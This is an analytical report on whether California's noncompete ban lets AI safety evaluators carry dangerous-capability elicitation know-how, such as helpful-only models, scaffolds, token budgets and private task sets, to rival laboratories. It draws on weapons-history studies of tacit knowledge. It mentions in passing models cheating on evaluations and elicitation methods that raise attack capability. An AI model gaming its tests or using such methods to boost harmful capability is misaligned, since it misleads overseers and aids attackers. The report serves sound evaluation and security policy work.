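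Comparing California with other states can't separate the effect of its noncompete law from the effects of everything else about California. A better test is to study a state that changes its law, ideally by mistake, while the rest of its economy stays much the same.

Michigan prohibited noncompetes from 1905, in terms much like California's, until the Michigan Antitrust Reform Act repealed the old statute along with other competition laws on March 27, 1985. Noncompetes then became enforceable. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, read more than twenty pages of legislative analysis and found no mention of noncompetes as a motive for the repeal. They also interviewed lawyers who had practised in Michigan at the time, one of whom said, "We backed our way into it." Less than two years after the repeal, the legislature added a rule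 that noncompetes had to be reasonable.

Because Michigan changed its law by accident, the change was not a response to inventors leaving, as it might have been if employers had lobbied for it. Marx and colleagues used patents to follow inventors from one employer to another. They compared the change in how often inventors moved in Michigan with the change over the same period in states that still did not enforce noncompetes, and adjusted for upheavals in the car industry.

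Inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employers once noncompetes became enforceable. The effect was strongest for inventors with firm-specific skills and those in narrow technical fields. Marx and colleagues had expected this, because a programmer who knows a common language can find work in an industry that doesn't compete with the old employer, while most companies that want a speech recognition scientist are competitors.

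An evaluator who specialises in testing models for biological risk is more like the speech recognition scientist, because there are only a few frontier laboratories and they all compete. But patents are an imperfect way to follow people, since they reveal a move only if the inventor files again at the new company. Car-industry inventors in the 1980s were also in a very different position from AI researchers with several offers.

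Noncompetes in Michigan also affected where people went. According to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), technical professionals there became more likely to switch industry than similar workers in other states, and those who switched earned less. Some apparently left their field because a noncompete kept them out of the jobs they were best at. A count of all job changes would miss this, because it treats an engineer who joins a rival the same as one who moves to an unrelated business. Noncompetes may therefore reduce moves between competitors more than they reduce job changes overall.

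Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that the ban increased those workers' mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. This study is the closest match to California's rule for AI staff because it examines a ban on noncompetes for technology workers and uses recent data. Still, Hawaii has no frontier laboratory and few local employers for technology workers, so the ban's effect there could be smaller or larger than it would be in San Francisco.

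*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) found that American companies become more productive when they hire AI workers from firms that have invested heavily in AI. The study used differences in how states enforce noncompetes as one check that the hiring caused the gain.

### Pay, shares and disagreements over safety

The ban lets researchers leave a laboratory but doesn't give them a reason to. It applies equally to moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and from Anthropic to OpenAI, so it can't explain why moves between the two ran eight to one in Anthropic's favour. It also can't explain much of the change at DeepMind, which went from 12 hires per departure in 2023 to two in 2026. California's 2024 amendments might have reassured a few people who wanted to leave London for San Francisco, but hardly enough to account for that fall.

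Money explains some of the movement. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. When staff considered leaving for a start-up founded by its former chief scientist, OpenAI reportedly offered them retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more. By 2026 shares in OpenAI and Anthropic had become more attractive because both companies were expected to list on the stock market. According to Axios, some researchers also worry that AI will soon do much of their work, and want to sell their expertise while it still commands a high price.

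People who left DeepMind, and some who stayed, gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the prospect of shares in a rival. Others disliked the shift from open-ended research to products. DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. Zeki's researchers think this may have made the laboratory less attractive to people who care about publishing. If so, the rules may have encouraged some researchers to leave with knowledge that DeepMind was trying to keep from competitors.

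Senior researchers also compare laboratories on access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue a preferred technical approach, according to Axios. These advantages would draw people towards a few well-equipped companies under any employment law.

Safety staff often say they left because they disagreed with their employer. Anthropic began with a group who left OpenAI over such concerns. When Leike left OpenAI, he complained that safety had come second to new products. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized", and that the removal of three safety-minded board members in November 2023 had convinced him to leave.

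Such statements are hard to weigh, because a researcher can sincerely prefer Anthropic's approach to safety and also care about the value of its shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried about new recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. Even if safety is the real motive, a noncompete could change where a researcher ends up. Someone in Leike's position would probably have left OpenAI anyway, but with a year to wait before joining Anthropic, they might have spent it at a university or a nonprofit and perhaps stayed there.

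Pay can weaken a noncompete too. A rival willing to offer $10 million for a researcher can wait for them or pay for a lawyer. DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to noncompetes of six to twelve months, yet SignalFire found an even more lopsided flow to Anthropic from DeepMind than from OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because DeepMind is larger and older than OpenAI and nobody knows how many of the people who left had a noncompete. Still, it suggests that a delay of some months won't stop most people who want to leave for a much more attractive laboratory.

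### How many moves the ban adds

If California's ban has the effect found in Hawaii, turning every 100 moves into 111, it is responsible for 11 of the 111, or about one in ten. The share could be higher for evaluators, because they are specialists whose likely next employer is a competitor, and evidence from Michigan suggests that noncompetes affect such people most. It could also be lower, because the laboratories offer so much money to recruit them.

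Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco has 40 people who know its dangerous capability evaluations well. Suppose also that 15% of them leave each year, close to the estimates for OpenAI, and that three in five leavers join a competitor, as at DeepMind. Six people would then leave each year, three or four of them for rivals. If the ban causes one in ten of the moves to rivals, it adds roughly one move every three years, and if it causes half, it adds nearly two a year.

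Half is probably too high, because it would mean that California's ban has several times the effect that Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues measured in Hawaii, even though these researchers have unusually strong reasons to move whatever the law is. For a laboratory of this size, the ban seems more likely to add between one move every three years and one a year, though nobody has measured its effect on evaluators.

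The estimate excludes moves that a noncompete would only have delayed, and these are probably most of the three or four moves to rivals each year.

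## What evaluation know-how consists of and where it is held

If California's ban leads to one extra move to a rival every year or so, the harm depends largely on what the departing evaluator knows. Suppose laboratory A wants to find out whether its next model could break into a company's network on its own and steal the customer database. To do so, A needs many small pieces of know-how. Some are in public guides, some are in A's private files, and some exist only in the judgement of the people who do the work.

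### From a threat to a score

A's evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, what obstacles they face and how an AI model could help. They then choose tasks that stand in for the real attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* divides the attack on this network into 32 steps, and its *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish them.

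AISI publishes that outline, but it and Irregular, a company it works with on cyber evaluations, keep some of their narrower hacking tasks private. If the tasks were public, the answers might end up in a model's training data. It is harder to write down why one task represents the danger well and another, equally difficult, doesn't.

The version of the model that A plans to sell would refuse to attack the network, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do it. The evaluators therefore need a "helpful-only" version, which the laboratory has not trained to refuse. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) counts refusals among the failures that evaluators should fix, because a small amount of further training is likely to remove them. A laboratory presumably keeps secret how it makes a helpful-only version without damaging the model's other abilities.

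Evaluation know-how also includes the prompts and the scaffold. METR's guidelines ask for at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way to manage tasks too long for the model's context window. In ReAct, a very simple scaffold, the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, which METR also uses, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. METR gives away some basic scaffolds, but it expected laboratories to have significantly better ones of their own.

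The evaluators also have to decide when to stop a run, usually by setting a limit on tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A low limit may cut off an attack that was going well, while a high one wastes money on runs that have already gone wrong. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, Irregular suggests looking for the limit at which the total cost of all attempts, divided by the number of successes, is lowest.

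Further training can raise the score again. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators practise on one set of tasks and keep another for the final test. They can keep training the model and improving the scaffold on the practice tasks, but if they fit the model and scaffold too closely to those tasks, the gains will not carry over to the test.

Grading is easy when the outcome is clear, such as whether the model stole a database, but even automatic grading goes wrong. In one METR experiment, the scoring code rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Models also cheat, so METR's staff look for runs that succeeded by exploiting the test and re-score them as failures. In biology, experts often have to read the model's work and judge it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was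 unlikely to be able to replace the specialised expertise behind a novel chemical or biological weapon, but objected that the decision depended too heavily on the subjective ratings of a few experts.

Finally, A's evaluators have to judge whether the score is too low. METR sorts failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability. For example, a bug may cut off half the instructions.
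- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that would cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if it stops checking, it will make more mistakes on other tasks.

Patterns in the scores can also reveal a problem. METR's example is a task marked out of ten on which a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8. This could mean that the instructions are ambiguous, that the software sometimes crashes or that a lucky guess earns a high mark. Someone has to read the runs to find out. METR also suggests that evaluators test their methods on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. This lets them check whether they can find an ability they know is there.

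METR wants evaluators to finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. The reliability of that declaration depends on their experience. METR described its guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", based on what its staff had seen work.

The table sorts this know-how by where it is held.

| Step | Published | Written down but confidential | Mainly in people's heads |
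|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Risk categories, thresholds, outlines of some tests | Detailed threat models, private task sets | Which tasks best represent the real danger |
| Removing refusals | The fact that a laboratory tests a helpful-only version | How it trains that version | Signs that the version has lost other abilities |
| Prompting | General techniques | Prompts tuned to an unreleased model | How a particular model tends to misread instructions |
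| Building the scaffold | Simple scaffolds, lists of useful tools | Internal scaffolds and their code | Which additions help and which get in the way |
| Setting the computing budget | Some limits, and scores at several limits | The same figures for unreleased models | When a long run is still worth continuing |
| Further training | Outline procedures | Training data and methods | When a model has learned the test and not the skill |
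| Grading | Rules for public tests | Answer keys, expert ratings, records of runs | Whether a plausible answer would work in practice |
| Checking for under-elicitation | Checklists, types of failure | Unpublished scores, notes on failed runs | When a low score looks wrong |

The confidential column is partly inference because outsiders cannot inspect a laboratory's files. The boundaries can also change, since a laboratory can publish a scaffold it once kept secret and a team can write down more of its craft.

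### How much elicitation changes a score

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from AISI and two universities, examines how much a model's score depends on the computing power it can use during a test. The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Each model had a large token budget, summaries of its earlier work when the run grew long, and the chance to submit more than one answer. It attempted every task ten times, half with feedback on whether each answer was right and half without.

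The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit beyond the one that evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
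| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gains on the software tests were small partly because the typical limits are already generous. Performance on software tasks rose by about 25% when AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends heavily on how weak the baseline test was.

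Letting a model submit again also added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra attempts added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it didn't. This feedback matters for dangerous capabilities because an attacker can often run code and see whether it works, while someone following a model's advice in biology gets feedback much more slowly.

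McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, which favors a model that can't reliably identify its correct answers. On most benchmarks, counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores. But they used no scaffolds built for a particular benchmark, so a more determined evaluator might have got higher scores from the same models.

The gaps in hacking tests are larger. In the March 2026 work with Irregular, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private tasks. About 8% of the tasks fell only after the limit went above 10 million. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

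success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the token budget adds about *b* points, so going from 25 million tokens to 50 million adds about as many points as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but costs ten times as much. Even so, the average attempt at the full limit cost only about $10.

A later AISI analysis expressed the gap as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the strongest recent models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Measured progress was also about 60% faster at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A laboratory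 that kept its old limit would underestimate both its current model and how quickly the next one might become dangerous.

An evaluator who moved from A to B could pass on the lesson about budgets in one sentence, but B's staff can already read it on AISI's website. This weakens the argument that large elicitation gaps make departing evaluators dangerous. A newcomer could still help B close the part of the gap that takes skill, and most of the evidence on the size of that part comes from METR.

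In an early study, METR (2024) used 195 fairly easy tasks to compare OpenAI's training of GPT-4 with its own attempts to improve the model from outside. OpenAI's training after the initial model raised the success rate from about 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools, new prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The study also showed that such work is easy to do badly, since two well-known public scaffolds performed noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

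Those models are long out of date, but METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a similar result. Claude Code and Codex are coding products from Anthropic and OpenAI, tuned to each company's own models. Using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, METR compared them with its plain scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, on the length of software tasks they could complete with a 50% chance of success. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token limit for Claude Code barely changed its result.

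A poor match between model and scaffold can lower a model's measured performance far more than a clever scaffold raises it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes with its own scaffold and less than an hour with the Codex scaffold, though on a slightly different set of tasks. METR's staff also read through failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the time horizon to 3 hours and 28 minutes.

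On software tasks, an experienced evaluator seems to be valuable more for avoiding mistakes than for knowing any secret method. This is less certain for biology and cyberattack tasks. METR pointed out in 2024 that developers had probably put less effort into training their models for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones, which would leave more for a skilled evaluator to find.

Evaluators outside the laboratories often test models much less thoroughly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. On an index of general ability that gives GPT-5 a score of 150, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time. That is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give their test dates, so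 Gringras and Salahshoor estimated them. Among the 746 scored papers that gave dates, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The audit measures the choice of model more than the quality of elicitation. It also found that researchers disclosed whether reasoning was switched on in 111 of 524 full papers on models that can reason before answering. Small omissions may add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculated that if nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's ability, together they preserve 0.9⁹, or about 39%. They noted that real settings interact and can offset one another, so this figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

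### What system cards leave out

Laboratories generally tell the public more about the outcome of a dangerous capability evaluation than about how they reached it. OpenAI (2026) put the Critical finding on Astra at the start of the model's system card and explained in its safety overview that "with the right tools and access" Astra could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Evaluators at a rival laboratory would want to know which tools Astra needed to do this.

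Anthropic discloses that it tests helpful-only models. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained model kept refusing. Anthropic also reports outside experts' assessments of its models' abilities in biology. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later card, summarises their view that Mythos 5.1 can do most of the steps but leaves narrow gaps and falls short of a world-leading expert. This summary gives the public a useful idea of the danger without identifying the gaps.

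Readers of a model report often can't tell how hard the laboratory tried to elicit the model's capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several companies' reports with STREAM, a standard for describing chemistry and biology tests. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all were weak on sample test material and on a full list of elicitation conditions. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspected that poor elicitation had lowered the score on one automated test, but found it difficult to tell from the public evidence.

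Safety frameworks like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework don't fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes turning a tolerable level of risk into measurable thresholds, the median was 17%. The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their practice, so a laboratory could have excellent private methods and still score badly.

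METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is direct evidence that some know-how is private. METR tested the model under a nondisclosure agreement, and the report lists assurances from OpenAI. One is that OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. This shows that METR thought it worth asking about them, but the assurance would also be true if OpenAI had none to share. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about its assumptions for forecasting future models. METR published summaries of the assurances and said it had not verified them independently.

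Laboratories may withhold these details for several reasons. Publishing test questions can spoil the test for the next model, a strong scaffold may be worth money, and some details would help an attacker. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies. Withholding a sample biology question may protect the public, but it is hard to see how withholding a token limit would protect anyone. AISI has asked evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, time and cost, and found that only some do so consistently.

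### When know-how is hazardous

A simple test of whether a piece of know-how is hazardous is to imagine giving it to someone who wants to cause harm and already has the best public model, a decent scaffold and everything on the internet. It is hazardous if it would let them do something they otherwise couldn't, or do it much sooner.

Elicitation methods can increase the ability they measure. A scaffold that lets a model finish a break-in during A's test could let the same model finish one for a criminal. METR gives this as a reason to elicit strongly, because thieves may improve a stolen model and ordinary users may try many approaches until one works. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, expertise and computing power. A good scaffold would help a less skilled criminal more than a well-funded hacking group, which could probably build its own.

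Items of evaluation know-how differ in whether they change what the model does or only what the evaluator sees. If A's staff correct code that rejected answers with extra spaces, the score goes up, but the model can't do anything new. Spotting a broken task, repeating runs to see how much scores vary, and catching a model that cheated also change only what the evaluator sees. This work is harmless and probably takes up much of an evaluator's week. Better prompts, scaffolds and training can be hazardous because they change what the model achieves.

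Most methods that change performance are still not very dangerous to pass on. A tool that helps a model keep track of a long task is useful for almost any work, and companies sell products that include one. METR's comparison suggests that, for software tasks, a criminal with a Claude Code subscription has a scaffold about as good as METR's. The worrying methods are more specific, such as a way to get a model past the one step in an attack where it usually fails. They may also be the methods for which a laboratory's evaluators have found the most room for improvement.

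A result can be hazardous even without the method behind it. Suppose experts disagree about whether any model can get through a certain type of defence. If A's evaluator mentions that the new model did it in an afternoon, an attacker learns that the attempt is worth their time. Negative results can also help, since someone who hears that nine approaches failed and one worked can skip the nine. The danger depends on how detailed the information is. The public already knows that Astra reached Critical, but the record of a successful run would contain the attack itself. A result about an unreleased model may also be of little use to an attacker until they have access to an equally capable one.

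Task sets reveal what experts fear. A well-made biology evaluation, for example, concentrates on the steps that stop amateurs from succeeding, so anyone who reads its questions learns which problems are worth solving. The answer key is more dangerous because it may contain correct solutions that experts worked out or gathered for the test, and these are useful even without an AI model.

Pieces of information that look harmless separately can also become hazardous together. The name of a task, the score on it and the tool that raised the score might each tell an attacker little, but someone who knows all three has a good idea of what to attempt and how to get a model to help. A's evaluators need all three to do their job, even if the laboratory stores them in separate files.

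## What a departing researcher can carry and what a new employer can use

An evaluator who leaves laboratory A for laboratory B and obeys every rule takes no files. The scaffold, the answer keys and the records of successful runs stay on A's servers, and the evaluator brings only memory and skill to B. Most of the research on what people can accomplish with memory and skill comes from older fields, in studies of people building lasers, bombs and biological weapons.

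### Lasers that would not work

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser, spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Scientists had published a good deal about it. Yet nobody Collins interviewed had managed to build one from written sources alone, including internal reports, though several had tried. One group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

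In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later said readers missed that the wire between a heavy capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short. A circuit diagram doesn't show this, so people who worked from one put the capacitor on the bench, and the wire came out too long. Anyone who had visited a working laser had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

The people who passed on the technique often didn't know which details mattered either. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Some recipients found this impossible. Others succeeded completely with electrodes they had filed roughly by hand, and an American group did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. An evaluator who moves from A to B could likewise bring some of A's mistaken beliefs about which details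 matter, along with its skills.

Of the 12 links through which the laser-building technique spread, only four involved someone moving long-term. The rest were visits and telephone calls, which are presumably much rarer between competing AI laboratories, at least when the subject is an unreleased model. Even the British universities saw one another as competitors and were guarded. One tactic was to answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, so the visitor left without details they hadn't known to ask about. A new employee can see what their colleagues are getting wrong and tell them, unless a duty to the old employer forbids it. Hiring may therefore matter more among frontier laboratories than it did among laser builders.

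A later case is closer to evaluation because the skill was in taking a measurement. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western laboratories tried for years to repeat the result and succeeded only in 1999, two decades after the original work. It attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge of how to make the measurement.

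### Bombs from memory

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that even nuclear weapons depend on skill that nobody has written down. If designers stopped work and taught no successors, they argued, nuclear weapons would to some extent be uninvented.

Part of the evidence came from interviews with designers at the American weapons laboratories, and MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes these interviews at length. By the 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. No program captured all the physics, so the designers relied on a feel for which predictions to trust. A newcomer with the right background needed about five years to become useful, and the United States had only about fifty good designers. One of them tried to put this knowledge into a classified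 textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

An evaluator who distrusts a low score makes a similar judgement, although nobody has shown that it takes five years to learn. The designers had a reason to stress their judgement, since its importance was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. But MacKenzie notes that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge.

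Britain's bomb project is the nearest historical parallel to an evaluator who changes laboratories. More than twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the war, and they had to leave the written records behind when they went home. They compiled a manual from memory, hoping it would save Britain from repeating the American work. (One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had taken papers with him. He was also spying for the Soviet Union.)

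The manual helped the scientists less than they expected. They could list the bomb's components and explain the principle, but none had seen every part of the work, and they often knew what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. They also had to redo experiments because the detailed numbers had stayed in America. Early plans assumed fewer than 400 staff for Britain's whole atomic research establishment, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, including over 1,000 on the weapon. It took five years to reach a first test, longer than the Americans had needed to invent the bomb.

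The Soviet Union had the documents but not the people. Fuchs supplied measurements and a detailed description in 1945, and Stalin gave the project top priority. It still took four years, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recall in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

These timings exaggerate the difficulty of moving knowledge, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material. MacKenzie warns against using them to estimate how long the design alone would take. Both countries' first bombs also worked. B already has computers, models and trained staff, so it starts from a much better position than Britain did in 1947.

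### Biologists who had to start again

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former staff of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes and concluded in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that a programme can gather the information and expertise it needs and still fail.

In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave the example of Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s. Its first staff included some of the country's best virologists, but they needed about five years to become competent at weapons work, even though experienced people from another facility trained them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades. Skill with one microbe was also little help with the next, so a programme that switched microbes had to start learning again.

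Some of her interviewees underestimated their own skill. When she asked whether terrorists could make such a weapon, they first said it would be easy. But when she asked them to go through the process stage by stage, they kept coming across things an outsider wouldn't know. An evaluator in an exit interview could just as easily overlook much of what they know.

Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, reviewed a book on weapons work and highlighted two findings relevant to job moves. A laboratory's written procedures usually reach another laboratory along with a researcher who can demonstrate them, partly because users keep changing the procedures without recording the changes. Both superpowers also had long delays and repeated failures when they moved weapons work to another site or team.

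This research also suggests a limit to the danger from what a biology evaluator remembers. Someone who learns that an unreleased model can help with a difficult step still has to carry out that step with living material. The same limit doesn't apply to a cyberattack, which is carried out on a computer.

### Software is easier to copy

Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, treat the bodily skill needed to build and handle equipment as a distinct kind of tacit knowledge. This skill accounts for much of the difficulty in reproducing work with lasers and microbes, but evaluators hardly need it. Copying a scaffold doesn't require getting the length of a wire right, as building a laser does. The copy may still fail on a different model or with a missing setting, but the computer records what happened, and the evaluator can change one line and try again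 within minutes. Nobody in Collins's study built a laser from written sources alone, whereas strangers download and run scaffolds that METR has published.

So the claim that some skill moves only with people is weaker for evaluation than for any of these older fields. Still, someone has to know which odd-looking results are worth investigating. A new team could learn this from enough failed runs, so hiring an experienced evaluator probably saves B months of mistakes but is unlikely to give it an ability it could never have developed itself.

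### When a hire changes the new employer's work

Management researchers call this "learning by hiring" and have used patent citations to detect it. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so if B's engineers start to cite A's patents after one of A's inventors joins them, B has probably learned something from the newcomer.

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, examined citations to important semiconductor patents. They found that knowledge tended to stay local only in certain regions, especially Silicon Valley, and that engineers' moves between companies affected how it spread there.

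In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to pass to the new employer if the company was less tied to its own past work, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and if the engineer worked outside the company's core technology.

If this holds for AI evaluation, B would learn most from A's evaluator in a subject B had neglected. A laboratory with an excellent cyber team and two people working on biology would gain more from a biology evaluator than from another cyber specialist. A laboratory with a large team and settled habits might hire someone very good and still not change how it works.

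Patents, however, are poor evidence of secrets. They show only what a company chose to publish, and lawyers and patent examiners add some of the citations. A scaffold or an unpublished capability result would not appear in them. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' study of AI hiring and productivity doesn't show what the new staff passed on.

### Twenty experts on how insights leak

The most direct study of AI know-how is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND, an American research organisation. It examines how outsiders could obtain the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. These "insights" include scaffolds, but not the trained models themselves.

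The researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts in AI research, safety, and hardware and software security. Ten attended in person and ten contributed separately. The researchers listed 44 ways of obtaining an insight without permission, and each expert answered yes or no on whether each was feasible for five classes of adversary. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and used the results to set five levels of security for laboratories.

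The least capable adversary is one person with limited security expertise, a few days, up to $1,000 and no existing access to the company. The experts thought even this person could feasibly obtain insights through former employees. Stolen passwords and badly configured systems were in the same group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these routes work mainly because the company makes mistakes, so the adversary needs little skill.

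According to an appendix, former employees may have information in digital or physical form, or in memory. Some might share it for ideological reasons, under pressure, for a bribe or to advance their career at a competitor, and others might reveal it by accident. Many may not realise that something they know is proprietary, which fits what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley heard from weapons scientists. The researchers added this risk specifically for insights. It was not in an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

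The finding is about what could happen, and yes-or-no answers from 20 people can't show how often it does. The appendix's only example is an American indictment of a man who allegedly uploaded a technology company's confidential information before leaving to start his own company. If the allegation is true, he copied files, so the case isn't evidence of what a person can take by memory alone. But a rival laboratory is far better placed than an amateur with $1,000, because it can employ the former insider for years and put them in meetings where the subject comes up every week.

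### Four things an evaluator might take

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six characteristics of an insight. Its size, the number of people with access to it, the medium it is held in, and how much outsiders can observe affect how hard it is to protect. Its transferability (how well it works on other models or tasks) and its shelf life affect its value to someone else.

The table applies these characteristics to four things A's evaluator might know after testing whether a model can break into a company's network. The entries are estimates because the RAND researchers did not rate these items, and a test result doesn't strictly fit their definition of an insight.

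| | One-sentence trick | Remembered result | Large scaffold | Judgement about under-elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A sentence | A few facts | Thousands of lines of code | Hundreds of remembered cases |
| Access at A | Anyone who runs the tests | Testers, and managers who decide on release | The engineers who build it and the evaluators who use it | A few experienced evaluators |
| Medium | Memory, messages, code | Memory, reports | Code, with the main ideas also in memory | Almost entirely memory |
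| Observability | Low | Low until A publishes it or releases the model | Low, unless A sells a similar product | Very low |
| Transferability | Uncertain, but B can test it quickly | High as a sign of what is possible | Low if A tuned it to its own model | Fairly high |
| Shelf life | Perhaps weeks or months | Until publication, or until B finds out for itself | Months without maintenance | Probably years |

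A departing researcher can take a simple trick to a new employer intact, such as stopping a run after two failed attempts and starting again from a summary. The researcher can explain it without any files, and the new employer can test it on its own models in an afternoon. But if the trick is that simple, someone there may soon think of it anyway. The TEA laser's inventors had a similar problem, since two other laboratories, one British and one French, were no more than six months behind them with a more advanced version of the device.

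The evaluator will remember the result in outline, including that A's model got into the network, but is unlikely to remember every command it used. Britain's scientists similarly kept the principle but not the numbers.

MacKenzie gives two examples of how even an outline of what others have done can encourage a team. Many people in France thought that only a superpower could build a nuclear weapon until Britain tested one in 1952. The French government committed itself to a bomb two years later. The Soviet team knew what had worked in America, so it felt confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once.

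Similarly, if B's model keeps failing the network test, B's staff might conclude that the task is beyond current models and move on. A newcomer who knows that A's model passed would push them to keep trying, perhaps without explaining why.

The evaluator can't reproduce the large scaffold's code from memory, since nobody can memorise thousands of lines, but remembers how it was organised, which parts raised the score and which took three months and achieved nothing. B would have to write its own version, but could skip the three months of failed work. This is much easier than rebuilding a bomb from a manual, because a programmer can test each part as soon as it is written.

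The evaluator can't leave behind their judgement about under-elicitation, even if A asks them to. B benefits from the start, whenever the evaluator looks at a suspicious score, but the rest of B's team will learn this judgement only by working with the evaluator for some time. Much of it is harmless because it only corrects misleading scores.

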